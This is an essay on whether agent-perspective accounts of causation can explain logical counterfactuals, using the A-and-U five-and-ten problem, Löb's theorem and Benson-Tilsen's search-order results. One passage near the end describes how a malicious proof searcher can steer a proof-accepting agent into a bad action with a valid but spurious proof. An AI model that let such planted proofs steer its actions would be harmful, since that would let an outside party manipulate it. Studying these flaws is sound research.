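# Can an agent-perspective account of counterfactuals cover a program reasoning about its own output?

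## What a program asks when it considers an output it will not give

A counterfactual is a claim about how things would be if something were different. Most philosophical work on the subject deals with events. For example, someone who left a match in its box might say that it would have lit if she had struck it. This is a physical counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had a physical event been different. People use such claims whenever they plan, and on a common view they need them to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a citizen who votes for X rather than Y. It is hard to see how that vote could be a choice unless the citizen could have voted for Y had they wanted to.

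A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Suppose two pocket calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. "If a loose wire had made the Paris calculator show 7337, the Tokyo one would still have shown 7336" is a true physical counterfactual. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, both calculators would show 7337" is a logical counterfactual. It also sounds true, but nothing could make its antecedent (the "if" part) true.

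Logical counterfactuals matter to researchers in agent foundations, the field that tries to describe mathematically what it is for a machine to reason and choose. A program that works out which output would be best is itself a fixed computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such a program's output to the answer to a sum. If a decision function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, and there is no possible world in which it outputs something else on that input. Yet the program has to consider other outputs in order to choose between them.

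### The programs A and U

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set the problem out with two very short programs. A is the agent. It is deterministic, it can read its own source code, and it must return either 5 or 10. U is the world. It runs A and pays, in dollars, whatever A returns, so that its whole code amounts to "if A returns 10, pay 10; if A returns 5, pay 5". A can read U's code too, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. (A program that has access to its own full text may sound paradoxical, but it is routine. Programmers call the trick quining, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to do it.)

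A should obviously return 10, but to work that out it has to compare what U would yield if A returned 5 with what U would yield if A returned 10. A's code already determines which of the two it returns, so one half of the comparison is about something that never happens. More generally, according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), the agent needs a hypothetical world in which "a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't", and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to build one.

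The best-known failure here is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program that knows its own code can prove that taking $10 would be worse than taking $5, and so takes the $5. *5 and 10*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a discussion forum for this kind of work, gives an informal version. The program knows that it always chooses the most money, so it reasons that if it takes the $5, the $5 must be more money than the $10. It therefore takes the $5.

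In Demski and Garrabrant's version, A searches for proofs about what each output would earn. It returns 5 if it finds a proof that returning 5 earns more than returning 10, and otherwise it returns 10. Surprisingly, given enough time to search, A always finds such a proof by way of Löb's theorem (a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs). According to that proof, returning 10 earns nothing.

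The proof contains no mistake. A returns 5, so "A returns 10" is false, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. "If A returns 10, U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, U returns 10" are therefore both true. A acted on a conditional of this kind, which can't help it choose an output.

The case interests Demski and Garrabrant because A knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount, yet a natural-looking method still fails. They do not fear that knowing their own actions will cause problems for future machines. A person who is certain she will take the $10 may make an absurd prediction when she tries to imagine taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still takes the $10. A can hold an equally absurd view about the $10 while it returns 5, and then no amount of further thinking will correct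 the mistake.

### Why "A returns 5" is a contradiction

Now suppose that A is a better-built program that in fact returns 10. Each step of its run follows from the one before by the rules of the programming language, so the run amounts to a proof that A returns 10. If we also suppose that A returns 5, then 5 = 10, because A has only one output. Subtracting 5 from each side gives 0 = 5, and dividing by 5 gives 0 = 1, which makes every number equal to every other. The supposition that A returns 5 therefore implies that U would pay five dollars, and also that it would pay nothing, and that it would pay a million.

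Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* recounts an argument of the same form by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone is asked what 5 + 7 is and answers "11". "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps down would lead to 0 = 1, so a person with 0 right answers would have 1.

A is asking what would follow if its code returned 5. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the machine and make it return 5, but that is a physical counterfactual about a device that runs A. What would happen after such a fault is the wrong evidence for A's question, because the fault may cause other problems too. Kocurek gives an example of the difference. A graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. Consider the claim that if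 this program were to print "Contradiction!", arithmetic would be consistent. The claim seems false, even though a malfunctioning computer could print the word when arithmetic is consistent, because we judge the claim on the assumption that the program runs as written. A's question makes the same assumption. Soares and Fallenstein draw this distinction when they say that the thing to vary is the logical output of the decision algorithm, not the physical output of the hardware.

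### What the standard semantics makes of it

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave counterfactuals their standard semantics around 1970. A possible world is a complete and consistent way for things to be, and some worlds resemble the actual one more closely than others. "If it were that P, it would be that Q" is true when Q holds in all the closest possible worlds in which P holds. In the closest worlds where she strikes the match, the match is still dry and the room still has air, so the match lights.

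There are no possible worlds, close or distant, where A returns 5. Q therefore holds in all such worlds, because there are none where it fails. This makes every counterfactual that begins "if A returned 5" true, whatever follows, and philosophers call such truths trivial or vacuous. Lewis accepted this result, and Kocurek quotes him as saying, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

Williamson, who sides with Lewis, thinks the claims do not *sound* trivial because people use a rule of thumb. When two outcomes exclude each other, people treat "if P, the one" and "if P, the other" as excluding each other too. The rule works whenever P is possible and fails when it is not. Williamson may be right about English, but his explanation doesn't help A, which needs one payoff for each output. A would still need a rule for picking which of the trivially true claims about returning 5 to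 act on, and that rule would be the missing theory.

A cannot avoid the difficulty by using conditional probabilities. The probability of a payoff given an output is the probability of both divided by the probability of the output. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is 0/0 when A is certain not to give the output.

### Impossible worlds

Many philosophers deny that counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are all trivially true. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It is surely true that if Hobbes had squared it, the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, but surely not true that if he had squared it, sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled. The usual way to keep both verdicts is to add impossible worlds, which can be thought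 of as descriptions that need not be consistent, and to let the closest world be one of these when the antecedent is impossible. Mathematical practice provides some evidence that such claims have real content. Kocurek cites an argument by Jenny that computability theorists depend on them when they study which problems *would* be solvable if some unsolvable problem were solvable, though a critic can reply that the phrasing is only a teaching aid.

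There are now many worlds where A returns 5, and the question is which one to choose. In one, U pays 5. In another, U still pays 10. Both are impossible, but the second differs from the actual world in one fewer place, so a naive count of differences makes it closer and implies that A's output makes no difference to its pay. A cannot rule this world out on the ground that U's code guarantees a payment equal to A's output. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains, once impossible worlds are allowed, a necessary connection between P and Q no longer secures the counterfactual from P to Q. A popular rule places every possible world closer than any impossible one, but here all the candidates are impossible. Beyond that there are scattered intuitions (a world with one T-shirt both white all over and black all over is closer than a world where every sentence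 is true), and the entry calls the ordering of impossible worlds "quite open". Someone has to specify that U's code still works as written while A's gives the wrong answer, and this specification is the only part a decider needs. Impossible-worlds theories have room for it but do not supply it.

### Starting from the one who decides

An agent-perspective account explains causal or counterfactual claims in terms of the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Huw Price and Jenann Ismael have developed such views for the physical case. Very roughly, the point of "if she struck the match, it would light" is to help someone who can strike the match decide whether to do so. The account does not start from a set of other possible worlds ranked by closeness.

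This looks promising for A, because A is deciding too. A's output is already settled, but that need not disqualify it, since if physics is deterministic, the vote of the citizen in the polling booth is settled too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) even argues that asking what a deterministic decision function might otherwise have done is just ordinary counterfactual reasoning in a deterministic world. If such a world were rewound and replayed, everything would happen as before, so nothing in it could have gone differently, yet people still reason about what would have happened if it had.

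That claim is too strong, because a slightly different but consistent past would have led to a lit match, whereas no past leads A's code to return 5. Still, the two cases are alike from the perspective of the agent deciding, and some writers in agent foundations already describe logical counterfactuals in a way that fits the agent-perspective account. *Functional Decision Theory* compares an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which are tools for evaluating actions rather than worlds that exist apart from any mind. Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, holds that supposing a different output for a fixed function makes sense only as a change to one's map, never as a direct claim about the territory.

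Demski and Garrabrant think that calling counterfactuals subjective, the agent's own invention, does not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, and we do not yet understand what. The five-and-ten problem strengthens this objection. From the standpoint of the program that returns 5, the $10 is worth nothing, and an account that appealed only to the agent's standpoint would have to endorse that judgment. An agent-perspective account must therefore also explain what makes some of an agent's suppositions good and others bad.

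For physical counterfactuals, physics supplies much of the answer. Someone deciding whether to strike a match remembers the past and not the future, and she lives in a world whose entropy (roughly, its disorder) grows in one direction of time. She can also intervene from outside, striking one match, leaving another alone, and comparing the results. Arithmetic has no time order or entropy, and nobody can change the sum of 6288 and 1048 from 7336 to 7337 to see what else changes. Running A on a machine takes time, but what the code returns does not depend on when anyone runs it, or whether anyone does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for finding out what depends on the output of a computation. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this perhaps the largest open problem for its theory.

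So the extension works only if its parts do. The sections below list what the physical account depends on, namely an open future, a direction in time and a push from outside, and look for a logical counterpart of each. They then combine the counterparts, compare the result with the accounts that agent-foundations researchers have built for their own purposes, and test it on decision problems, beginning with A and U.

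## What the physical account depends on

Agent-perspective accounts of causation go back to some remarks by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality* (1929). Ramsey wanted to know what people mean when they call the past settled. They can't only mean that it is past. Nor can they mean that present events have no bearing on what to believe about it, because people learn about the past from present events all the time. A wet street is a sign of earlier rain. What is true, Ramsey thought, is that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". (A volition is an act of choosing.)

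The words "for us" are essential. Other people can treat someone's choice as a sign of her past, and so can she later, but while she is choosing, she treats it as bearing only on the future. Ramsey concluded that "I cannot affect the past" expresses a fact about the speaker's degrees of belief. For someone who is deliberating, he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". *Epilogue: Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* explains that he offered this as a psychological analysis of causal judgment and thought it was a mistake to look for a metaphysics of causation.

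Ramsey was willing to read a decider's conditional "If I do p, q will result" as "either I don't do p, or q", which is the same weak if-then that led the program A to return 5. But he added that the decider is not trying to discover whether p is true, since it is in her power to make it true or false. Unless she establishes q outright, she can establish "either not-p or q" only by showing that p is false or by finding a link between p and q. If she cannot yet rule p out, she has to rely on the link, which is what she needs for choosing. The program A could use a proof that went through its own output, so its conditional about the $10 was not guaranteed to rest on such a link.

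In *The practical arrow* (2023), Price calls the two attitudes Enquiry and Decision. In Enquiry a person tries to fit her beliefs to the world, while in Decision she tries to fit the world to what she has decided.

### Agent probabilities

Philosophers have often tried to explain causes in terms of probabilities. Roughly, A causes B if A makes B more likely. But two things can occur together without either causing the other. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, distinguishes causal laws from laws of association, which state how often two things occur together. Her best-known example is a letter from a life insurance company whose policyholders lived longer than average, although nobody could expect to live longer by buying a policy. Someone deciding whether to buy one therefore needs to know more than the statistics.

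Ismael and Price (2006), in their joint talk *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, suggest an explanation that doesn't require the world to contain causal laws on top of the associations. They compare causes with "here" and "now". A woman with a perfect map of a city can't use it to walk home until she knows which point on the map is *here*. Nobody infers from this that the city has an extra property of hereness that the mapmaker forgot. She needs the word because she has to act from her own position in the city, and Ismael and Price think she may need the idea of causes for a similar reason.

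Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, appeals to agency and effective strategies in order to keep spurious causes out of a probabilistic theory. Peter Menzies and Price developed the idea in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), where they introduced agent probabilities. An agent probability is the probability of an outcome given an act, as judged by the one who is freely choosing that act. If we write it as P_agent, then A causes B when

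P_agent(B | A) > P_agent(B | not A).

The correlation between A and B must persist when someone freely chooses to bring A about. Menzies and Price blamed the neglect of this option on the empiricist tradition since Hume, in which philosophers asked what a person could learn about causes by observing and forgot that people also act.

Price's commentary illustrates this with a correlation between growing up in Berlin and craving doughnuts later in life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of adults grew up in Berlin, and that 80% of them have the craving, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 adults, 80 of the 100 who grew up in Berlin crave doughnuts, as do 180 of the other 900. An observer who meets someone with the craving should put the chance that they grew up in Berlin at 80 out of 260, or about 31%, up from 10%.

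Now suppose that an experimenter picks adults without regard to where they grew up and induces a craving for doughnuts in them. Only 10% of her subjects grew up in Berlin, the same as in the general population, so for her the craving is not evidence of a Berlin childhood. Parents who choose to raise a child in Berlin, however, can expect an 80% chance of the craving, while parents who choose another city can expect a 20% chance. This assumes that the correlation isn't due to a third factor, such as the sort of family that moves to Berlin.

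| | For an observer | For someone who brings the condition about |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, given a Berlin childhood | 80% | 80% |
| Craving, given a childhood elsewhere | 20% | 20% |
| Berlin childhood, given a craving | 31% | 10% |
| Berlin childhood, given no craving | 3% | 10% |

The childhood therefore causes the craving and the craving does not cause the childhood, although for an observer the correlation holds both ways.

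The definition depends heavily on the words "free choice". If the experimenter induced cravings only in people from Berlin, all her subjects would have had Berlin childhoods, but the cravings would not have caused those childhoods. Her choice of subjects must not depend on where they grew up, because that is the fact whose dependence on cravings she is testing. Interventionists such as Judea Pearl and James Woodward state this requirement without mentioning people. They define an intervention as a change to one variable that cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations intact. A coin toss can come close to this, as a person's choice can. But the definition uses causal language, and interventionists accept that they can't define an intervention without it. Menzies and Price hoped to start from something more basic, namely what the act is like for the agent who chooses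 it.

### Why the act is open to the one who chooses

If a friend who knows a woman well can predict that she will order a doughnut, why should the order be an "ultimate contingency" for her but not for him? Ismael and Price discuss an answer by the decision theorist James Joyce, who holds that a rational agent can legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. They think this is nearly right but badly put, because a rational person shouldn't ignore evidence. If she can leave something out of account without error, it is not evidence for her.

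Their own explanation is that at the moment of choice there is no gap between representing the act and doing it. "This is what I do" is both a judgment about the act and the act itself. Since making the judgment makes it true, the facts can't constrain it in the way they constrain a prediction. The woman may keep a mental map of everything around her, past and future, but she can add her own order to it only by ordering. (Ismael supports a related claim with machines that defy prediction, which the next section takes up.)

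This freedom covers only the act itself. Joyce also allowed the agent to revise, at will, how probable her act is given some state of the world. Ismael and Price object with the case of someone deciding whether to jump into a river. She can't choose how likely it is that she has jumped, given that she is wet a fraction of a second later. That probability is the inverse of the chance that she gets wet if she jumps, which her choice depends on. If she could adjust that chance as she liked, she would have no basis for predicting what jumping would do. A decider therefore needs some beliefs that stay fixed while the act is open. This matters in A's case, where supposing a different output threatened to undermine all of arithmetic.

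To explain which beliefs should stay fixed, Ismael and Price treat a law of association as a rule for drawing maps: whenever you put an X on the map, put a Y there too. Some of these rules become unreliable when X is one's own act. The rule "where there is a doughnut craving, mark a Berlin childhood" works for an observer, at least probabilistically, but fails for the experimenter who induces the craving. Causal laws are the rules that remain reliable even when X is one's own act.

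People find out which rules those are by trying things. Ismael and Price imagine someone who can't tell whether she is driving a bus or a tram, so she turns the wheel and sees whether the vehicle turns too. She could still mistake a tram for a bus if hidden cables were guiding it along a path that happened to match her movements. They don't see this as a problem, since people can also be wrong about what time it is now, and nobody denies that "now" depends on one's standpoint.

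An obvious objection is that many causes, such as earthquakes, are beyond anyone's control. Ismael and Price reply that people extend what they learn by relying on symmetries in the laws of association. A tram is still a tram if it is moved from Lisbon to Sydney or built larger, so an experiment on one tram is informative about others. This helps when an inaccessible cause resembles an accessible one, but it is less clear how much the two can differ. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that our experience of agency can't fully describe the conditions under which we talk about causes. That may be true of causal talk as a whole, but it is less of a worry for A, which is asking about an output that it produces itself. The worry would return if someone wanted the account to cover what would follow from a different answer to any sum at all.

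### From low entropy to acting with foresight

So far nothing explains why free choices make a difference to the future and not to the past. Price (1992) says in *The Direction of Causation* that a theory of causation has to account for two facts: if A causes B then B doesn't cause A, and effects almost never come before their causes. The basic laws of classical physics don't help, because they are symmetric in time. If they permit a motion of particles, they also permit its reverse.

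In *The Open Universe* (2023), Ismael starts from this physics and tries to recover the practical arrow, her name for our feeling that our actions can change the future but not the past. She borrows her starting points from the philosopher of physics David Albert: the laws, a rule that gives roughly equal probability to every microscopic arrangement compatible with what someone can see, and the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe had very low entropy in the distant past.

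Suppose an observer sees a half-melted ice cube in a glass of warm water. In nearly all of the many molecular arrangements that would look like this, the ice goes on melting, so she should expect it to. If she ran the same calculation backwards without a further assumption, she would conclude that the cube had probably formed by chance out of plain water. The Past Hypothesis, the assumption of a low-entropy past, excludes such histories. Under this assumption, the cube was most likely bigger before, and the observer can treat it as a trace of an earlier, more ordered state.

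This is how the world comes to be full of records. A person looking at a snowy slope can see from the tracks which way a skier went, but she has no comparable way to tell which way the next skier will go. Ismael agrees with the physicist Roger Penrose that knowing less about the future is not enough to explain why it seems open. When a landscape comes into view bit by bit, we don't suppose that the unseen part is still undecided. We feel that we can affect the future, not just that it is hard to guess.

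Ismael moves from knowledge to influence by considering a person who has the same information as before and asking what she should expect from each thing she might do. If she walks across a sandy beach, she should expect footprints. If she drops an ice cube into warm water, she should expect to find it half melted a few minutes later. A house she builds is also a trace, though a longer-lasting one. On this view, the effects of an act are the records it will leave, and they lie in the future for the same reason that our existing records are of the past.

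An intelligent agent can use these expectations to decide whether to perform an act. Her knowledge of the world then changes the facts it is about. Ismael uses the term "interference" for the way a system's own representing and predicting changes the facts it represents. The agent can act on any forecast she makes of her own future, for instance by preventing what it predicted, so the forecast can't be more stable than her decisions.

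Ismael points out that she has assumed no causal arrow and has used no counterfactuals, only hypotheticals about what to expect given an act. The direction in time comes entirely from the entropy gradient. Representing itself does not orient a system towards the future, and she states that the self-reference in her argument is time-symmetric. This makes her account hard to apply to a program such as A, which can represent itself but has no entropy gradient.

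She also denies that the openness comes only from our coarse senses. Even a being that knew the exact microscopic details of everything in its past could not work out its future from them, because in relativity there are always events too distant for any signal from them to have arrived yet, and these can affect what happens next. A's ignorance can't be of this kind, because everything that bears on its output is in its source code.

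### A mind that only watches

Price accepts most of Ismael's account but thinks something is missing from it. He first considers the idea, suggested by some of Ismael's remarks, that self-reference turns an observer into an agent. His counterexample uses two angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In Price's version, they observe Berlin in the 1980s and make no decisions about the material world. They are not gods, so the future often surprises them.

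Price then gradually makes the angels' situation more like ours. Each angel sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what she will do. Next, the predictions begin to disturb the Berliner in ways the angel can't foresee, so some predictions undermine themselves. This is interference in Ismael's sense, yet the angel still isn't deciding anything. Finally, Price replaces the angel with a mind that has the same relation to its own body as the angel had to the Berliner. It observes itself, and its observations change what its body does, but it never uses them to get anything it wants.

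The physicist Jim Hartle had called a creature like us an IGUS, an information gathering and utilising system. Price's creature is an IGNUS, which gathers information without utilising it. It can ask what will happen if its body walks across a beach, and correctly expect footprints, but it cannot walk across the beach in order to leave them. Price concludes that such a mind would have no sense of control over the future, and that agency requires an organisation which self-observation alone doesn't provide. He thinks Ismael already presupposes this, since she speaks of choosing and acting throughout, but it is easy to overlook. Similarly, a program that models its own code doesn't choose its output unless it also lets its conclusions about each output determine which one it returns.

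Not everyone agrees that the direction of causation needs an agent. Price discusses Michael Dummett, who imagined intelligent trees that can observe the world but can't intervene in it. Dummett thought the trees could have a thinner concept of cause than ours, because they would want explanations. If they watched a world running backwards, they would see an apple roll along the ground, gather speed and leap up to attach itself to a branch. They would fail to explain this by what came before, and would learn to explain events by what came after. The asymmetry would therefore be a feature of what they observed. But Dummett also held that our full concept of cause depends on our experience of acting, and that we could not have come to believe in causal laws without it. The thinner concept would not be enough for a decider anyway, because a tree could explain a craving by a childhood but would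 have had no chance to learn which correlations hold up when someone acts on them.

Price's more serious complaint concerns the past. To explain the practical arrow, Ismael must explain both why we can affect the future and why we can't affect the past in the same sense. Price finds her persuasive about the future, but an act is connected with earlier events too. When a Berliner chooses a particular doughnut, an angel may learn from her choice that she grew up in the city. In Ismael's terms, the choice is a record of her childhood, much as footprints are a record of a walk. Ismael then has to explain why the Berliner shouldn't choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin.

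It would be absurd for her to pick the doughnut in order to be a native, even if she had forgotten where she grew up, though an angel who was fond of her and hoped she was a native could sensibly hope that she would pick it. According to Price, if she picked it for that reason, she would be choosing for the sake of the result and no longer out of a childhood habit, so the usual correlation between the choice and where she grew up would break down. Physics provides evidential links from the act to both the past and the future, but her deliberation breaks the links to the past because it comes before the act.

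This seems right, though it adds to Ismael's account more than it refutes it. She argues that any prediction of what an agent will do has to pass through the agent's decision, so once the agent is deciding, evidence about which way they were likely to go is irrelevant. That argument would supply the missing piece, and Price concedes that she could use interference to answer. But the argument depends on when the decision occurs, and the facts about ice cubes and footprints don't settle that on their own.

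Price describes a thought experiment in which people act on a virtual world where entropy runs in the opposite direction to their own, so that apples leap into the trees. These people would still deliberate before they acted, by their own clock, and would regard what came afterwards as the part they could affect. Their practical arrow would then run against the entropy of the world they acted on. In practice the arrows coincide, and Price thinks this is no accident, since creatures like us could not exist without an entropy gradient. But if he is right, all a decider strictly needs is for her deliberation to lie on one side of the act. Entropy makes this possible for physical creatures, and something else might make it possible for a computation.

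### In what sense causes depend on us

Woodward charged that Menzies and Price's view of causation is implausibly subjective. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) replies that their account is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, but grants that it lacked some elements that Woodward rightly stresses. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) tries to settle the dispute by distinguishing several things the charge might mean.

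Price had argued that the direction of causation depends strongly on the agent's perspective. Intelligent creatures might live in a region of the universe where entropy runs the other way from ours. They would remember what we call the future, and would think that causes come after their effects in our time order. Since their perspective is as good as ours, Price concluded that the distinction between cause and effect is like that between "us" and "them", which changes with the speaker.

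Ismael accepts that Price's creatures are possible but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. She compares them to the people in a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam whose lakes contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Most philosophers respond that this chemical isn't water, even if the people there call it "water". The word picks out what plays a certain role *for us*, and "cause" might work the same way. When Ismael asked students and friends about Price's creatures, they were divided, and most had no strong view. She concludes that our use of "cause" was never designed for such cases. A competent speaker has to know that "near" depends on where the speaker is, but many competent speakers have no idea that the direction of causation has anything to do with them.

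Ismael thinks simultaneity is a better comparison. According to relativity, two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, which is set by a state of motion. People used the word for centuries without knowing this. Physicists discovered it by finding a deeper structure that is the same in every frame. Ismael finds the equivalent structure for causes in Pearl's work, where patterns of covariation in the world let us work out what would happen in hypothetical situations. To get a direction of influence, someone has to choose which variables to treat as exogenous, meaning free to vary from outside the model, and which to let respond. Formally, one could choose later variables as the free ones and ask how the past would vary with them. We seldom do so because the answers don't help us decide what to do.

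Pearl adds that if a model included the whole universe, interventions would disappear, and causes with them, because nothing would be left outside the model to intervene. Ismael concludes that Price is right about why we have causal concepts and why they have the direction they do, and that Woodward is right that causal claims are about the world. Making sense of causal concepts requires knowing about the agents who use them and what they use them for, but the concepts don't describe those agents.

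Ismael's distinction shows how an agent-perspective account can avoid endorsing whatever a confused agent believes. The agent's situation determines which questions she asks, and a structure that doesn't depend on her determines the answers. The experimenter can't change 10% to 31% by feeling differently about it. However, this solution works only if such a structure exists, and Ismael thinks the amount of it varies between concepts. Spatial concepts have a great deal, since "near" and "far" depend on a rich set of distances. The value of a dollar and the beauty of a rainbow have very little, since most of what we can say about them concerns human practices. Causation lies in between. Anyone who extends the account to logical counterfactuals has to say how much structure underlies them. This matters for A because a program that returns 5 because its reasoning is confused has lost real money.

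### The checklist

An account of this kind for physical causes depends on five conditions.

1. **An act not settled for the decider.** Others may be able to predict it, and physics may determine it, but she can put it on her map of the world only by choosing. Without this condition she could establish a conditional about an act by proving that she won't perform it.

2. **Limits on what the decider can compute.** Price describes the causal viewpoint as a "mix of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability", and the ignorance is as necessary as the rest. Ismael's agent sees ice cubes and footprints, not molecules. If she could calculate her own act before she had finished deliberating, it would no longer be open to her.

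3. **A direction of dependence.** Some facts have to stay fixed while she considers different acts, and others have to vary with the act. In the physical case the line between them follows time. Ismael traces this to entropy and records, and Price adds the position of the deliberation relative to the act.

4. **A way of varying the act that breaks misleading correlations.** The experimenter who induces cravings regardless of birthplace has one, and so does the person who turns the wheel to see whether the vehicle follows. An observer who only collects statistics is stuck with the 31%.

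5. **Use of the answer in choosing.** What the decider concludes about each act has to affect which one she performs. The IGNUS could meet every demand on its powers of observation and would still fail here.

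## Not knowing one's own output

The first condition on the checklist is that the act is not yet settled for the one deciding. Ismael supports this condition with an argument about self-reference. Her opening examples are machines, so it looks like the easiest condition to apply to a program such as A.

### A question that a computer cannot answer

Ismael imagines engineers who load a computer with every physical fact they can find, from the laws of physics to facts about the monkeys of Costa Rica. People type in questions, and the computer displays the answers on a screen. Then someone asks whether the computer is about to answer "no". Whether it displays "yes" or "no", the correct answer was the other one.

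The question is about an ordinary physical event, the appearance of a particular word on a certain screen at a certain moment. A second computer could answer it correctly, but no extra information would help the first one. The engineers also can't exclude only this fact, because other facts depend on it. If a camera records the screen, or someone reads the word and tells a friend, then facts about the recording and the friend depend on the answer too.

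Ismael's other example is a simple deterministic switch that goes up or down. A player who stakes $1 wins $10,000 if she predicts which way it will go. But she has to reveal her prediction to the switch, which its builder has programmed to do the opposite. She loses even if she knows exactly how the switch works, while an onlooker who hears her prediction and keeps quiet can be right every time. Ismael calls such machines counterpredictive devices.

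In both cases the interference is negative, because giving an answer makes that answer false. Interference can also be positive. If someone asks the computer whether the word it is about to display is "yes", either answer will be correct. The difference is easiest to see by comparing each answer the computer could display with the answer that would then be correct. It can answer truthfully only where the two match.

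| Question | Correct answer if it displays "yes" | Correct answer if it displays "no" | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there monkeys in Costa Rica? | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Is the word about to appear "no"? | no | yes | none |
| Is the word about to appear "yes"? | yes | no | "yes" and "no" |

This part of the argument is logical, since the table contains no entropy and "about to appear" could be replaced by a label for one particular output. Ismael compares the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The same can happen with code that nobody runs. For example, if a program searches for a proof that it returns 0, and returns 1 if it finds one, a formal system that proves only truths can't contain that proof.

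Without the thermodynamics, the argument no longer explains why interference runs towards the future or shows that a decider has any openness. Ismael's human agents can defy a forecast, like the one who settles on the cautious option, hears her partner say "Oh, I knew you'd do that", and angrily does the opposite. Logic doesn't require a program to be able to defy a forecast. A program that always prints 7 can prove that it prints 7 and then print it. If a program's code makes its output follow its predictions, the interference is positive, as it is for A.

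### How A proves what it will do

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, A tries to prove sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U pays x, and if A returns 10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. A returns 10 unless it proves one with x greater than y before its time runs out.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U pays 5, and if A returns 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
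2. A's search will turn up that proof, or another one that favours the 5, so A returns 5.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

So far this only shows that P would be true if someone could prove it. Löb's theorem supplies the rest. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem holds for any formal system that can express enough arithmetic:

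If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true, and might expect the system to prove □P → P for every sentence P.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Arithmetic can express self-referring sentences for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove that L is provable, and combining the two proves P. So if L is provable, P is provable. But the system has already proved that if P is provable, P is true, so if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and P follows.

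*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* poses a puzzle in which the theorem is misread as the statement (□P → P) → P. Ordinary logic would then imply that every unprovable sentence is true, including 2 = 1. The theorem requires the system to have *proved* □P → P, and merely supposing it is not enough. Without that proof, the system has not proved L, the sentence used in the theorem's proof, and the last step fails.

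In A's case the system can prove it, because steps 1 to 5 rely only on the source code of A and U, which the system can inspect. So P is provable, and A finds a proof and returns 5.

In Ismael's terms this is positive interference. The proof about A's output leads A to give that output, which makes the proof's conclusion true. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof as input, checks that it is valid, and performs whatever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious proof searcher can make this agent take a bad action by giving it a valid proof that the action is best. Ismael's angry partner, by contrast, could defy a correct prediction.

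### What A has to know about its own search

Step 2 assumes that A will find a proof if one exists. A stops searching after a fixed time, so "provable" has to mean "provable within A's limit", and the limit must be long enough for the proof to fit. It also helps that A returns 5 if it finds a proof and 10 otherwise, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is a slight cheat. If A instead looked for any proof about what its outputs earn, shortest first, and then chose the better output, it would take the $10, because U's code is so simple that the straightforward proofs of what each output earns are very short. But if U were replaced by a program that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the straightforward proofs would grow while the misleading ones stayed about as short.

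Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines how search order matters. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these programs were meant to make precise.) He removes the time limit by giving the program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given sentence has a proof. For each output, the program goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one the oracle confirms. If the program provably does not return 10, the oracle will confirm any payoff for returning 10, so the program stores the first payoff on the list.

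Benson-Tilsen proves that such a program always stores either the true payoff of an output or the first payoff on its list, and he derives a rule for what it will do. Applied to U, with ties going to the 10, the rule gives these results:

| First payoff checked for returning 5 | First payoff checked for returning 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | 5 |
| $10 | $0 | 5 |
| $0 | $0 | 10 |
| any | $10 | 10 |

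The program returns 5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the 10 is less than both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the 5. U is the same in every row, but the order of a list determines whether the program earns $5 or $10.

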